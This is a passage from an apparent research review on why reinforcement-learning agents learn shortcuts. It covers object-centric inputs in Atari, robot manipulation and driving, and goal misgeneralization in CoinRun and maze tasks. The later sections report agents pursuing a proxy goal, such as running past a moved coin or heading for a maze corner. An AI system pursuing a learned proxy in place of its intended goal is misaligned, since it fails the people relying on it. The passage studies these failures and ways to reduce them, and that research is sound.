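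Labelling objects by category may make an agent less robust. In the last row, replacing the enemies in Amidar with pigs hardly affected the pixel agent, but the agent with planes lost four fifths of its score. A likely reason is that the extractor puts pigs in a different category from the usual enemies, so they appear in a plane that was empty throughout training. The agent with binary masks, which receives a pig as just another white shape, played as before.

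### The stopped opponent again

Pong is the better test of shortcuts because stopping the opponent doesn't change how any object looks. In the main version of this test, the game always carried out the action the agent chose. The researchers also ran a version in which the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, as it had during training.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent stops, with random repeats |
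|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4 | −7 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 12 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 17 |
| Coordinate list | 21 | −21 | −19 |

All six agents won ordinary Pong 21 to 0. When the opponent stopped between shots, the agent with the coordinate list lost 21 to 0. Although it had the cleanest description of the scene, it did worse than the pixel agent. The agent with object masks conceded about one point per game.

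Object masks lose their lead in the last column, where random repeats reduce the object-mask agent's score to 12 points and planes score higher. In a game without any randomness, an agent can win many points with the same sequence of moves, so a score of 20 may partly reflect one sequence that happens to work. The effect can be large, as with a pixel agent trained with C51 that scored 18 against the stopped opponent without random repeats and 1 with them.

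For binary masks without random repeats, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 20, and for planes from −1 to 20. Each interval comes from three training runs, and the most likely explanation for the wide range is that some runs learned to follow the ball and others did not. If so, the same input and algorithm can produce an agent with or without the shortcut.

### Does an agent need a list at all?

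The researchers concluded from results like these that an agent can generalise better without explicit symbols or an extraction pipeline built for each game. SCoBots, by contrast, assume that the scene should first be turned into a list of named objects. If a blanked-out picture works better than a list, the symbols may be unnecessary, at least for robustness.

The proposed explanation is that convolutions are local. In the standard three-layer Atari network, each unit of the last convolutional layer receives input from a 36-by-36-pixel patch of the 84-by-84 image. The two paddles in Pong are about 65 pixels apart at that scale, so no unit in that layer can respond to both. But when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, both fit into one patch, and a single unit can detect whether the ball is above or below the paddle. In a coordinate list, the opponent's height and the ball's height are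 just two numbers, and neither is nearer to the agent's paddle than the other.

Locality may well contribute, but it can't be the full explanation, because the pixel agent also has convolutions and it fell to −4. The layers after the convolutions combine information from the whole screen, so a convolutional network can still learn to compare the paddles. Masking the background should make little difference in Pong, since the background is almost entirely one colour.

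The coordinate-list agent also had disadvantages unrelated to its symbolic input. It received two frames while the others received four, and it averaged only 49 points in ordinary Breakout, against 290 for the pixel agent. A fairer test of locality would train a network without convolutions on object masks. If that network also scored far worse against the stopped opponent, the convolutions would explain why the convolutional mask agents did better.

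Other lists have done much better. When the opponent in Pong was invisible, the agents that Derstroff and colleagues trained with positions relative to the agent's paddle kept their scores, while the scores of those trained with absolute coordinates collapsed. Locality does not explain the difference, because both kinds of list present the ball and the opponent in the same way. The failure of one coordinate list therefore does not show that lists are a mistake. The way a list expresses positions matters, and the network that processes it probably matters too.

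The experiments also relied on an extraction pipeline. All the masks came from *OCAtari*, which needs separate decoding rules for each game. In principle, a binary mask requires less information than an object list because objects don't have to be named or matched between successive frames, and a general segmentation model might be able to supply it. The experiments didn't use such a model, so they don't show whether the robustness would survive its errors.

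The difference in inspectability is clearer. A person could blank out the opponent in a mask or delete its plane, much as Delfosse and colleagues deleted it from a list. But the convolutional network has no rule that would lead anyone to suspect that it relies on the opponent.

### When the description leaves out the cause

Changes to the gameplay in other games were much harder on the masked agents:

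| Game and change | Ordinary image | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Coordinate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |

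In Freeway, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than whether the agent's input described objects. No PPO agent did well on the clear road, whatever its input. With random repeats, two pixel agents trained with refinements of DQN scored 38.5 (C51) and 40 (M-DQN) on the same variation, higher than in the original game.

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a winding river and must avoid the banks. The variation replaces the river with a single straight channel of constant width. The pixel agent lost 15 per cent of its score, but a pixel agent trained with DQN improved from 8,987 points to 13,066, so the change does not seem to make the game harder. But the agents with masks or planes lost about two thirds of their scores.

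This is because the masks leave out the river. In the original game, the masked agents still scored slightly more than the pixel agent. The researchers suggest that an agent can learn the river's course by playing, which works only as long as the course stays the same. The masked agents may have used ships and other objects as landmarks for the riverbanks, which only the pixel agent could see.

Simplifying the scene created a dependence that the pixel agent largely avoided. The position of the banks determines which way the jet should turn. Once the extractor drops that position, the policy has to rely on a shortcut, something that merely correlates with it. The missing maze in Ms. Pac-Man poses the same problem, though the pixel agent, which can see the maze, also failed there. Blüml, Dillies and colleagues acknowledge more generally that masking helps against visual distractions, but agents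 remain vulnerable to changes in how a game works.

### Adding objects to the image

An obvious response is to give the network both the objects and the image. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) does this with object channels, called planes in OCCAM. Each channel is a binary image that marks detected objects at their original positions. An ordinary convolutional network can take these channels as extra layers of its input without being redesigned.

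In controlled tests on Atari, object channels substantially improved zero-shot robustness while scores on the original games stayed competitive. Agents given both object channels and raw pixels were also more robust than agents given pixels alone, and they needed less experience to learn.

OCCAM attributed robustness to removing everything but the objects. The later journal paper instead treats abstraction as a trade-off against fidelity and presents object channels as a bridge between pixel-based and object-based agents. This fits the Riverraid result, since an agent that keeps the image can still see the river banks.

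An agent that receives only binary channels cannot react to a boxer's colour. Adding the image removes that guarantee, and whether the agent then reacts to colour depends on training. Adding the image also can't remove the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle appears in both the channels and the image, although clearer information about the ball might make an agent less likely to learn the shortcut.

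### A loss of 7 per cent or a collapse?

The published figures for pixel agents seem to conflict. In the HackAtari study, most pixel agents lost more than half their performance on most games. Derstroff and colleagues also used variations from HackAtari, but their pixel agent lost only 7 per cent, while their object-based agents with absolute coordinates lost far more. Taken at face value, this second set of results would mean that pixel agents are fairly robust and that object lists make agents less so.

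One difference is training length. The agents in the HackAtari study trained for 200 million frames and those of Derstroff and colleagues for 40 million, and longer training might tie an agent more closely to the original game. But short training does not protect an agent, because the pixel agent in the OCCAM experiments collapsed in Boxing, Pong and Riverraid after 40 million frames, also using PPO and training code from the same public library.

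Longer training did not consistently go with higher scores. After 200 million frames, PPO scored 39 points in Freeway with the cars stopped at the edge, compared with only 7 after 40 million frames in the OCCAM experiments. Against the stopped opponent in Pong, the agent trained longer did worse, scoring −15 compared with −4. The networks may also have differed, and with only a handful of training runs, the differences in score could easily be due to chance.

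The measures also differ. The HackAtari study compares an agent's score with random play, while Derstroff and colleagues compare it with the lowest possible score:

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\text{org}}$ is the score in the original game, $r_{\text{var}}$ the score in the variation and $r_{\min}$ the minimum, and the loss is $1-\varrho$. In Pong the choice hardly matters, because random play scores close to the minimum of −21. In Boxing it matters a great deal. The OCCAM pixel agent fell from 96.3 to −2.4 when the boxers changed colour. If random play scores 0.1 in both versions, that is a loss of 103 per cent by the HackAtari formula. With a minimum of −100, the other formula gives

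$$\varrho = \frac{-2.4 + 100}{96.3 + 100} = 0.50$$

so an agent that has lost all its skill appears to have kept half of it.

The choice of test variations probably matters most. Derstroff and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong instead of stopping it, and their pixel agent's performance did not drop. Stopping the opponent might have caused a large drop.

The OCCAM scores can be used to estimate how far such choices can move an average. They cover 11 games with at least one variation, and the measure above can be applied to the pixel agent's score in each, with a minimum of zero except in Boxing and Pong. With the same agents, games and formula, and with the two highest and two lowest results dropped, the average loss is 22 per cent when the variation with the smallest loss is used for each game and 60 per cent when the one with the largest loss is used.

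Averages of this kind also hide individual failures. Derstroff and colleagues, like the HackAtari study, discard the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so performance could collapse completely in two of their ten games without changing the average. Their pixel agent was not robust in general, since just shifting the picture ruined its play.

The 7 per cent figure therefore doesn't rule out severe failures elsewhere, and it is a poor guide to how pixel agents do on HackAtari as a whole. Comparing agents within that study is more useful, because they all faced the same variations under the same measure. In the altered games, agents given object lists with absolute coordinates did worse than pixel agents, and those given relative coordinates did about as well, so the object lists gave no clear advantage by themselves.

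### What extraction removes and what it keeps

The pattern in these results follows from what an extractor does. Suppose a Pong screen contains the ball's height b, the opponent's height o and the background colour u. An extractor φ that passes on only the objects' positions turns the screen into

$$\varphi(b, o, u) = (b, o)$$

If only the colour changes, the extractor's output stays the same, so the policy gives every action the same probability as before, however it was trained. The same is true for any other cue that the extractor discards, provided the extractor works correctly on the new screen.

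If the opponent stops, o changes, and so does the policy's input. How strongly the policy reacts depends on what it learned, and the extractor did nothing to make it rely on b rather than o. The correlation of 0.996 that Delfosse and colleagues measured in Pong is between the positions of two objects, so it is just as strong in an object list as on the screen. The invented agent with two weights was also object-based, since it received distances instead of pixels, and it still came to rely on both the ball and the opponent.

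Extraction can even introduce cues that the screen does not contain, such as the order of the objects in the list, which has nothing to do with the game. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list at test time and left the scene unchanged, their simple networks lost between 85 and 93 per cent of their performance with both absolute and relative coordinates. The transformers were unaffected because their design ignores the order of the objects. A suitable network solved this problem completely because the order is never needed to play. But a network can be designed to ignore the opponent's paddle in the same way only if someone first decides that the paddle doesn't matter.

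## Do the gains hold outside Atari?

Objects are easy to work with in Atari because the sprites are flat, the background rarely changes, and most of the agents described so far read positions from the console's memory. A robot has to find a cube in a camera image, often while its own arm is in the way. Most work on such tasks comes from other research groups and usually represents each object as a learned vector instead of named coordinates.

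### Tasks that require comparing objects

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early systematic test. They trained several extractors on unlabelled images, then trained PPO agents on the extractors' output for 2 million steps. In four of the five tasks, a red ball moves among coloured shapes:

- object goal: reach the blue square without touching anything else;
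- object interaction: push the blue square into a corner;
- object comparison: reach the only object that has no duplicate;
- property comparison: reach the object with a unique colour or shape.

Separate object vectors helped mainly in the two comparison tasks. In the goal task, most agents succeeded more than 80% of the time, whatever their input. In the interaction task, SLATE, the best slot method, only matched an ordinary convolutional network, and Slot Attention failed. In the comparison tasks, most slot methods nearly matched an agent that received the true objects, while agents that divided the image into fixed regions failed.

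The network that processes the objects also mattered. The table shows SLATE's success rates when the policy compared the slots by attention and when a simple fully connected network received them all at once.

| Network | Goal | Interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Fully connected | 90% | 3% | 23.8% | 22.9% |

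In the fifth task, a robot finger has to touch a blue object in a 3D scene before any other object. SLATE often split objects across slots, but the agent using it learned faster and succeeded more often than the others, including the one that received the true objects.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the agents on new numbers and colours of objects without further training. Agents with slots generally coped with the new numbers. New distractor colours hardly mattered in the goal and interaction tasks, where the target looked the same, but they hurt every successful agent in the comparison tasks. The agent given the true objects fell from almost 100 per cent to 30 per cent or less. Its input gave each object's type as a number, and each new colour came with a number it had never received. The pigs in Amidar probably caused the same problem.

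### Robots that copy demonstrations

Trial and error with a real robot arm is slow and can damage the arm, so many robots learn by imitation. The policy learns, without a reward, to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. A shortcut is then a cue that predicts the expert's action but is not the reason for it.

In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) trained policies for a simulated arm on 2,000 demonstrations per task. They compared SAVi, the video version of Slot Attention, with DINO and R3M, two pretrained networks that each summarised the image in a single vector. For the test, they changed the colours or sizes of the distractors, or the colour of the background. The table shows success rates over 300 attempts.

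| Change | Push cube, R3M | Push cube, SAVi | Pick up cube, SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 69% | 56% |
| New distractor colours | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| New background colours | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| New distractor sizes | 76% | 56% | 51% |

R3M never completed the second task, and DINO completed neither. SAVi's advantage was clearest with new distractor colours, where it lost 14 percentage points and R3M lost 62. With new distractor sizes, SAVi lost slightly more than R3M. In a third task, none of the policies put the cube in a bin. SAVi's policy carried the cube to the right place but did not let go, perhaps because the cube already seemed to be in the bin from the single camera's angle.

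These results do not isolate the effect of the slots, because SAVi was trained on images from these tasks, while R3M and DINO were trained on other data and kept fixed. DINO's score of zero is also suspiciously low for such a widely used network, and may reflect the set-up more than a general weakness of single-vector summaries.

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison. One of their models adds Slot Attention to DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, so it can be compared with DINOv2's ordinary grid of 196 feature vectors. They kept the vision models fixed and trained policies on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on four tasks with a real arm, such as putting cans into a bin. The table gives success rates after each change.

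| Visual input | Simulated: distractors | Simulated: textures | Simulated: lighting | Real: distractors | Real: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 grid | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia grid | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 grid | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Slots on DINOv2 | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots on DINOv2, trained on robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

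Slots clearly helped with new textures and lighting. With distractors, the slots trained on ordinary photographs did worse than the plain grid in simulation but better on the real robot. Each real-robot figure comes from 48 attempts, so 8 and 29 per cent correspond to about 4 and 14 successes. The difference is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The distractors lowered the success rate because the model had only ten slots. When a scene contained more objects than slots, a distractor and the object to be grasped could share a slot. The robot-video model with ten slots succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the original scenes and 46 per cent with distractors. With 20 slots, it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on both. The extra slots kept the distractors separate, but in simpler scenes they split single objects into parts, which made the policy's task harder.

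*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* varied only the scene's appearance and clutter. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested new placements of a cube and its goal. With the same policy network and frozen DINO features, 14 slots gave a success rate of 55.0 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for a single vector per camera and 31.7 per cent for a coarse grid of 32 vectors. The number of vectors therefore does not explain the advantage of slots.

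Li and colleagues suggest that the single vector and the grid encourage shortcuts because they mix the cube with background details that happened to accompany it in training. They did not measure this, and their test is poorly suited to detecting it. Training and test placements come from the same random process, so a misleading cue would work equally well in both, unless it arose by coincidence in the 1,000 demonstrations. Slots may instead help simply by making the cube easier to locate.

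The same design succeeded in only 5.3 per cent of attempts at stacking one cube on another. In 72 per cent of attempts, the robot never grasped the cube. The arm hid the cube from one of the two cameras as it approached, and the slots had no memory of earlier frames, so better features for visible objects would not solve the problem.

### SegDAC: as many tokens as there are objects

Brown and Berseth (2026), in *SegDAC*, avoid choosing a number of slots in advance, and their agent learns from reward instead of demonstrations. It processes each camera image in five steps:

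1. A detector draws boxes around whatever matches a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background".
2. A segmentation model turns each box into an outline.
3. For each outline, the program averages the feature vectors of the image patches it covers. The result is one vector, or token, per object.
4. The program adds information about the position of the object's box to its token.
5. An attention network, the actor, chooses a movement from all the tokens and the robot's joint positions.

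A second attention network, the critic, estimates the return of a proposed movement, and the actor learns from these estimates. The vision models stay fixed throughout. The number of tokens can change at every step, and in one episode it ranged from 5 to 21. An object that briefly disappears from the list does not necessarily ruin the attempt, partly because the agent encountered such gaps throughout training.

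Brown and Berseth trained agents on eight simulated manipulation tasks for a million steps each, without varying the tasks' appearance. They then changed the camera, lighting, colours and textures at three levels of difficulty. The hardest changes were designed to be confusing, such as making the table the same colour as the cube. SegDAC's typical return was 15 per cent higher than that of earlier methods with easy changes, 66 per cent higher with medium ones and 88 per cent higher with hard ones.

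The strongest rival, SAM-G, uses a segmentation model to blank out irrelevant parts of the image, much like the object masks tested on Atari. MaDi learns from reward which pixels to hide. The table gives returns in four tasks after the hard change of table colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brackets show the difference from the return in the original scene.

| Task | SegDAC | SAM-G | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|
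| Push a cube | 0.60 (+33%) | 0.40 (−21%) | 0.06 (−86%) |
| Pull a cube | 0.35 (−31%) | 0.12 (−1%) | 0.09 (−81%) |
| Pick up a cube | 0.11 (−68%) | 0.09 (−11%) | 0.02 (−95%) |
| Pull a cube with a tool | 0.14 (−81%) | 0.11 (−53%) | 0.03 (−95%) |

SegDAC had the highest return in all four tasks, but SAM-G lost a smaller share of its return in three of them. Averaged over all eight tasks, SegDAC lost 28 per cent of its return when the table colour changed, and SAM-G lost 22 per cent. When the object's texture changed, they lost 24 and 25 per cent respectively. At least for these two changes, SegDAC's lead over SAM-G comes from having learned the tasks better rather than from being less sensitive to the change. Both were much more robust than MaDi.

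Keeping the objects separate seems to matter. When Brown and Berseth replaced the tokens with a single average vector from the same vision model, performance fell in seven of the eight tasks. Leaving out the boxes' positions slowed learning and made it less reliable. This may help explain why a similar combination of segmentation and DINOv2 features failed in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, which left out the objects' coordinates.

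### Predicting the world object by object

All the agents so far in this section choose an action directly from the current scene. Others first learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. An object-centric world model makes this prediction for each object. In its simplest form, it takes the vectors of the n objects and an action, and predicts the next vectors and the reward:

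$$(\hat z^1_{t+1}, \dots, \hat z^n_{t+1}, \hat r_t) = f(z^1_t, \dots, z^n_t, a_t)$$

The agent can then practise on predicted sequences instead of in the real environment, or compare the predicted results of several plans before acting. Researchers hope that a model that has learned how one block moves when pushed can apply this to other blocks and arrangements. *SOLD* (2025) describes such a model for robot manipulation that learns from pixels without labelled objects.

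*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) combines a model of this kind with a policy that learns which objects to ignore. The agent, STICA, gives every object a score between 0 and 1, multiplies the policy's attention to the object by that score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives 0.4 of its attention to the goal, 0.4 to a patch of floor and 0.2 to its own token, and the scores are 0.9 for the goal and 0.1 for the floor. The products are 0.36 for the goal and 0.04 for the floor, while the policy's own token stays at 0.2. After rescaling, the goal gets 60 per cent of the attention and the floor 7 per cent.

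STICA averaged 12.4 points on eight tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated vehicle with a first-person view has to reach targets or press buttons among obstacles. DreamerV3, a leading agent whose world model describes the whole scene at once, averaged 10.2. This comparison leaves out safety violations, which the benchmark also counts. DreamerV3 was clearly better in one of the simplest tasks, with 19.1 points against 13.6. In tests with parts of STICA removed, the object-centric world model alone added little, but the attention scores made a substantial difference.

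Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causality" to mean dependence between tokens, explicitly not causal inference, so in Pong even the opponent's paddle could get a high causality score. Their attention maps show the agent concentrating on the target, but they did not test the agent in changed environments.

A good world model does not guarantee a good policy, either. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano et al., 2025) introduces DLPWM, a world model that describes each object by its position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. After training on seven combinations of shape and colour, DLPWM reconstructed images somewhat better than DreamerV3 and predicted them about as well, both for those combinations and for two new ones.

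The policies that used DLPWM nevertheless did worse than DreamerV3 at lifting a cube. They learned to reach it but had trouble grasping it. Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the object and found that the object's description began to shift about ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close. They suspect that these shifts mislead the policy just as it has to grasp. This is plausible, but they trained with only two random seeds and did not test their proposed remedy of smoothing the descriptions over time. They also tested only the model's images, not the policy, on the new combinations.

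### New appearance, new physics

Nearly all the changes described so far in this section affect how the scene looks or which objects it contains, not how objects respond to an action. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change. Their main task is to push a T-shaped block into a given position. A planner generates 300 sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and improves on the best 30. After 30 rounds, it acts on the plan whose predicted slots are closest to those of the goal image.

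The first experiment varied only the quality of the slots. Planning succeeded more often as the slots separated the objects better, with a correlation of 0.96, until further improvements stopped helping. With good slots, the planner succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time.

When objects changed colour, the planner with slots was the most robust. Performance fell moderately for a planner using an ordinary grid of pretrained DINOv2 features, and collapsed for one whose vision network was trained from scratch on the task. In a second task, moving a cube with a robot arm, slots and the grid were about equally robust. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that much of the robustness comes from the pretrained features and that slots are not the main source. In the robot studies, slots or tokens also often came from large pretrained vision models, so a comparison with a network trained from scratch would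 overstate the benefit of object-centric states. The fairest evidence for slots comes from comparisons where both sides use the same features, as with DINOv2 in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*.

Every planner failed when the shapes of the objects changed. An L-shaped block turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed at the same point, so the models' predictions were wrong. This is a harder test than stopping the opponent in Pong, where an agent that has learned to follow the ball needs no new knowledge. Even someone who understands how a T-shaped block moves has to work out how an L-shaped one will. The failure therefore shows a limit to what the models learned about physics, but it is not evidence of a shortcut.

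Early signs suggest that object-centric models can do better with new shapes. *ORD-WM* (2026) describes a model that accounts for objects' 3D shapes. It tests the model by replacing a bowl with bowls of other shapes while keeping the robot's movements the same. The model predicted that the gripper would lift two of the bowls but not a third, which looked plausible given how the gripper touched it. The paper did not compare these predictions with what a simulated robot would do, and no policy had to act on them.

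### A shortcut in a driving planner

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) provides the clearest test for a particular shortcut outside Atari. Its planner drives a car in the CARLA simulator and learned to imitate a rule-based expert. It receives the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and traffic lights, and a simple map of the road. The planner is very good by ordinary measures, scoring 74.7 points on one set of routes, slightly more than the expert's 73.

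Gerstenecker and colleagues then edited a scene in which construction work blocks the car's lane:

| Edit | Right response | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|
| Move the site to the opposite lane | Drive straight on | Swerved as if its own lane were blocked |
| Move the site to the side of the road | Drive on, with little or no adjustment | Swerved anyway |
| Keep the warning sign, remove the cones | Drive around the sign | Failed to react |

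The planner had learned to perform a fixed manoeuvre whenever it encountered cones, largely regardless of where they stood. This worked in training because construction sites varied so little. Like the simplified Atari games, the test made the task easier, in this case by moving the obstacle out of the lane. The planner still failed, even though it had a perfect list of objects. The evidence consists of example scenes, so it does not show how often such failures occur.

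The object list did make the shortcut easier to find. Removing the cones takes one edit to the list, whereas removing them consistently from camera images and laser scans would take much more work. This helps even when the planner is an unreadable attention network, as it is here.

A real-robot experiment in *CUPID* (2025) could be adapted into a similar test for manipulation. The robot has to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to occur with a white background. In the test, the background was always white, and the policy succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. It often failed by pulling horizontally, which made the book on top fall. The policy used ordinary images, so the experiment does not compare object-centric states with pixels. Repeating it with slots would be informative, because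 the policy could still use the background's colour if one of the slots represented the background.

None of the comparisons of slots or object tokens above includes a test like this. Testing with new colours and textures can show that a policy depends on appearance, but not that it relies on a misleading object, as the Pong agents did. Nazirjonov and colleagues found a hint of a different shortcut. A training method that hides some slots and makes the model predict them from the others raised planning success with poor slots from 73.3 to 85.3 per cent when the model also received the robot's own position. Without that input, it lowered success from 74.7 to 52.0 per cent. They suspect that the model was relying on the robot's position instead of learning how the visible objects interact.

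### Few readable decisions

Almost none of these agents have readable decisions. STICA provides attention maps, which have the same weaknesses as importance maps in Atari. SegDAC's tokens correspond to recognisable objects, but each token is a long vector without named properties, and an attention network chooses the movement. The table-football agents take readable relative coordinates as input, but their policy is not readable. The exceptions, such as the driving formulas in INSIGHT and the rules that selected among ready-made robot skills in Kintsugi, come from work on readable policies.

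Distilling one of these robot policies into a decision tree would first require named quantities, such as the distance between the gripper and the cube. DLPWM comes closest to supplying them, because it gives each object's position separately. But its position estimates shift as the arm approaches, so a rule that closes the gripper below a certain distance could be using the wrong distance when the gripper is near the cube.

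## Can varied training or causal models remove the shortcuts that remain?

Object extraction keeps the correlations between objects, and deleting a misleading object, such as the opponent in Pong, works only if the agent can play without it. Researchers can instead keep every object and either vary the training games until the misleading cue stops predicting success or try to learn which objects' movements cause other objects to move.

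### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The clearest evidence for varied training comes from CoinRun, the platform game in which agents ran past the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on new levels. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like. The obstacles vary, but the coin is always at the far right.

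Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents learned to get past obstacles in levels they had never encountered. But running right collected the coin in every training level, so the variation between levels did not train them to look for it.

An agent can often reach a moved coin without seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5 per cent, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues ran a clearer control experiment with a different network and learning algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had mostly been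 running into the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just going right. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned different shortcuts, so someone who looked only at the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

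When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and randomising more levels helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an online post, describes the same experiment. One commenter read the post's chart as a drop to about a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position varied more, which may be a drawback of the added variety.

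The altered levels don't have to cover every position, either. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each level, the agents then found coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese within a region near the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as a cue until that region was quite large.

### Why a few altered levels can be enough

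The invented two-weight Pong agent shows how 2 per cent could make such a difference. Suppose training has given the ball and the opponent a weight of 0.1 each. In an ordinary frame, the ball is 24 pixels above the agent's paddle and the opponent is 26 above it, so the weighted total is 2.4 + 2.6 = 5 and the agent moves up with a probability of 0.993. In a frame with a stopped opponent, the ball is 30 pixels below the paddle and the opponent is 26 above it, so the total is −3 + 2.6 = −0.4 and the probability of moving up is 0.40.

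If the choice of move matters equally in both frames, the average size of the update is roughly proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of going up. This is 0.0066 in the ordinary frame and 0.24 in the altered one, about 36 times as much. If altered frames made up 2 per cent of the total, they would therefore account for about 40 per cent of the total size of the updates. Their updates are also useful because the right move in them is down, so they raise the ball's weight and lower the opponent's, whereas ordinary frames raise both.

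This works because the agent is still undecided in the altered frames. If it already followed the opponent with near certainty, it would seldom try the right move and would have little to learn from. This is one reason to vary the game from the start of training instead of correcting the agent afterwards.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and 96 of them then learned to find a second object. When a maze contained two objects, preferences from the first stage still affected which one the agents chose, even preferences for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents also formed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature.

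These runs leave open whether later training can remove a shortcut, because the old goal object was absent from the second stage and the agents were never penalized for pursuing it. In CoinRun with moved coins, by contrast, an agent that runs right misses the reward. Still, retraining on corrected levels may not produce the same agent as training on them from the beginning.

### How many levels, and who chooses them?

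*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a general condition under which altered levels are too rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal but otherwise plays perfectly loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible return, and α is no greater than ε, then training can end with that policy, though the network might still learn the right goal.

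The experiments used a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the corner, it had to be elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the levels before the mouse reliably looked for it. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The dish case is closer to Pong, where the misleading cue is also an object that nearly always goes with the right one. These figures and the 2 per cent in CoinRun suggest that the necessary share is often small but differs a lot between games.

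A training program can also find the informative levels itself. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best possible expected return and the one the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The mouse's regret is high when it runs to an empty dish and never finds the cheese, and almost zero when it finds the two together. If the program keeps the levels with the highest regret and trains on them more often, the rare levels that separate the cheese from the dish become common in training, without anyone having to work out in advance that the dish is the problem.

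In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method also edited old levels to make new ones and computed the best possible return exactly. It avoided the wrong goal at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. In most games, nobody can compute the best return. A version that estimated it from earlier attempts did worse than random sampling in a game with keys and chests.

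Selecting levels can't help if the level generator never separates the two objects. When no training level separated them, the method worked only if its random edits could produce levels that did. Ordinary Pong has this problem because its opponent always follows the ball, so someone would first have to make the opponent's behaviour adjustable. The reward also has to be right in the new levels. In Kangaroo, for example, regret-based selection would presumably look for levels where the agent could raise its score by punching more monkeys.

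Armstrong and colleagues, two of them at the company Aligned AI, asked a person to recognise the right goal instead. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward there. Their algorithm proposed two goals that fitted the original training, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of the test levels. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary. It too needed levels in which the coin had moved.

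### What random colours leave untouched

Most attempts to vary training change only the picture. Image augmentation recolours, shifts or otherwise alters the agent's images but leaves the right action the same. *DeGuV* (2025) states the aim formally. For a state s and its altered copy s̄, the network f should produce the same internal description:

$$f(s) = f(\bar{s})$$

Recolouring a Pong frame leaves the ball and the opponent's paddle at the same heights, and shifting the frame moves both by the same amount. The correlation between their heights is as strong in the copies as in the originals. Augmentation can therefore teach an agent to ignore the colour of the opponent's paddle, but not its position.

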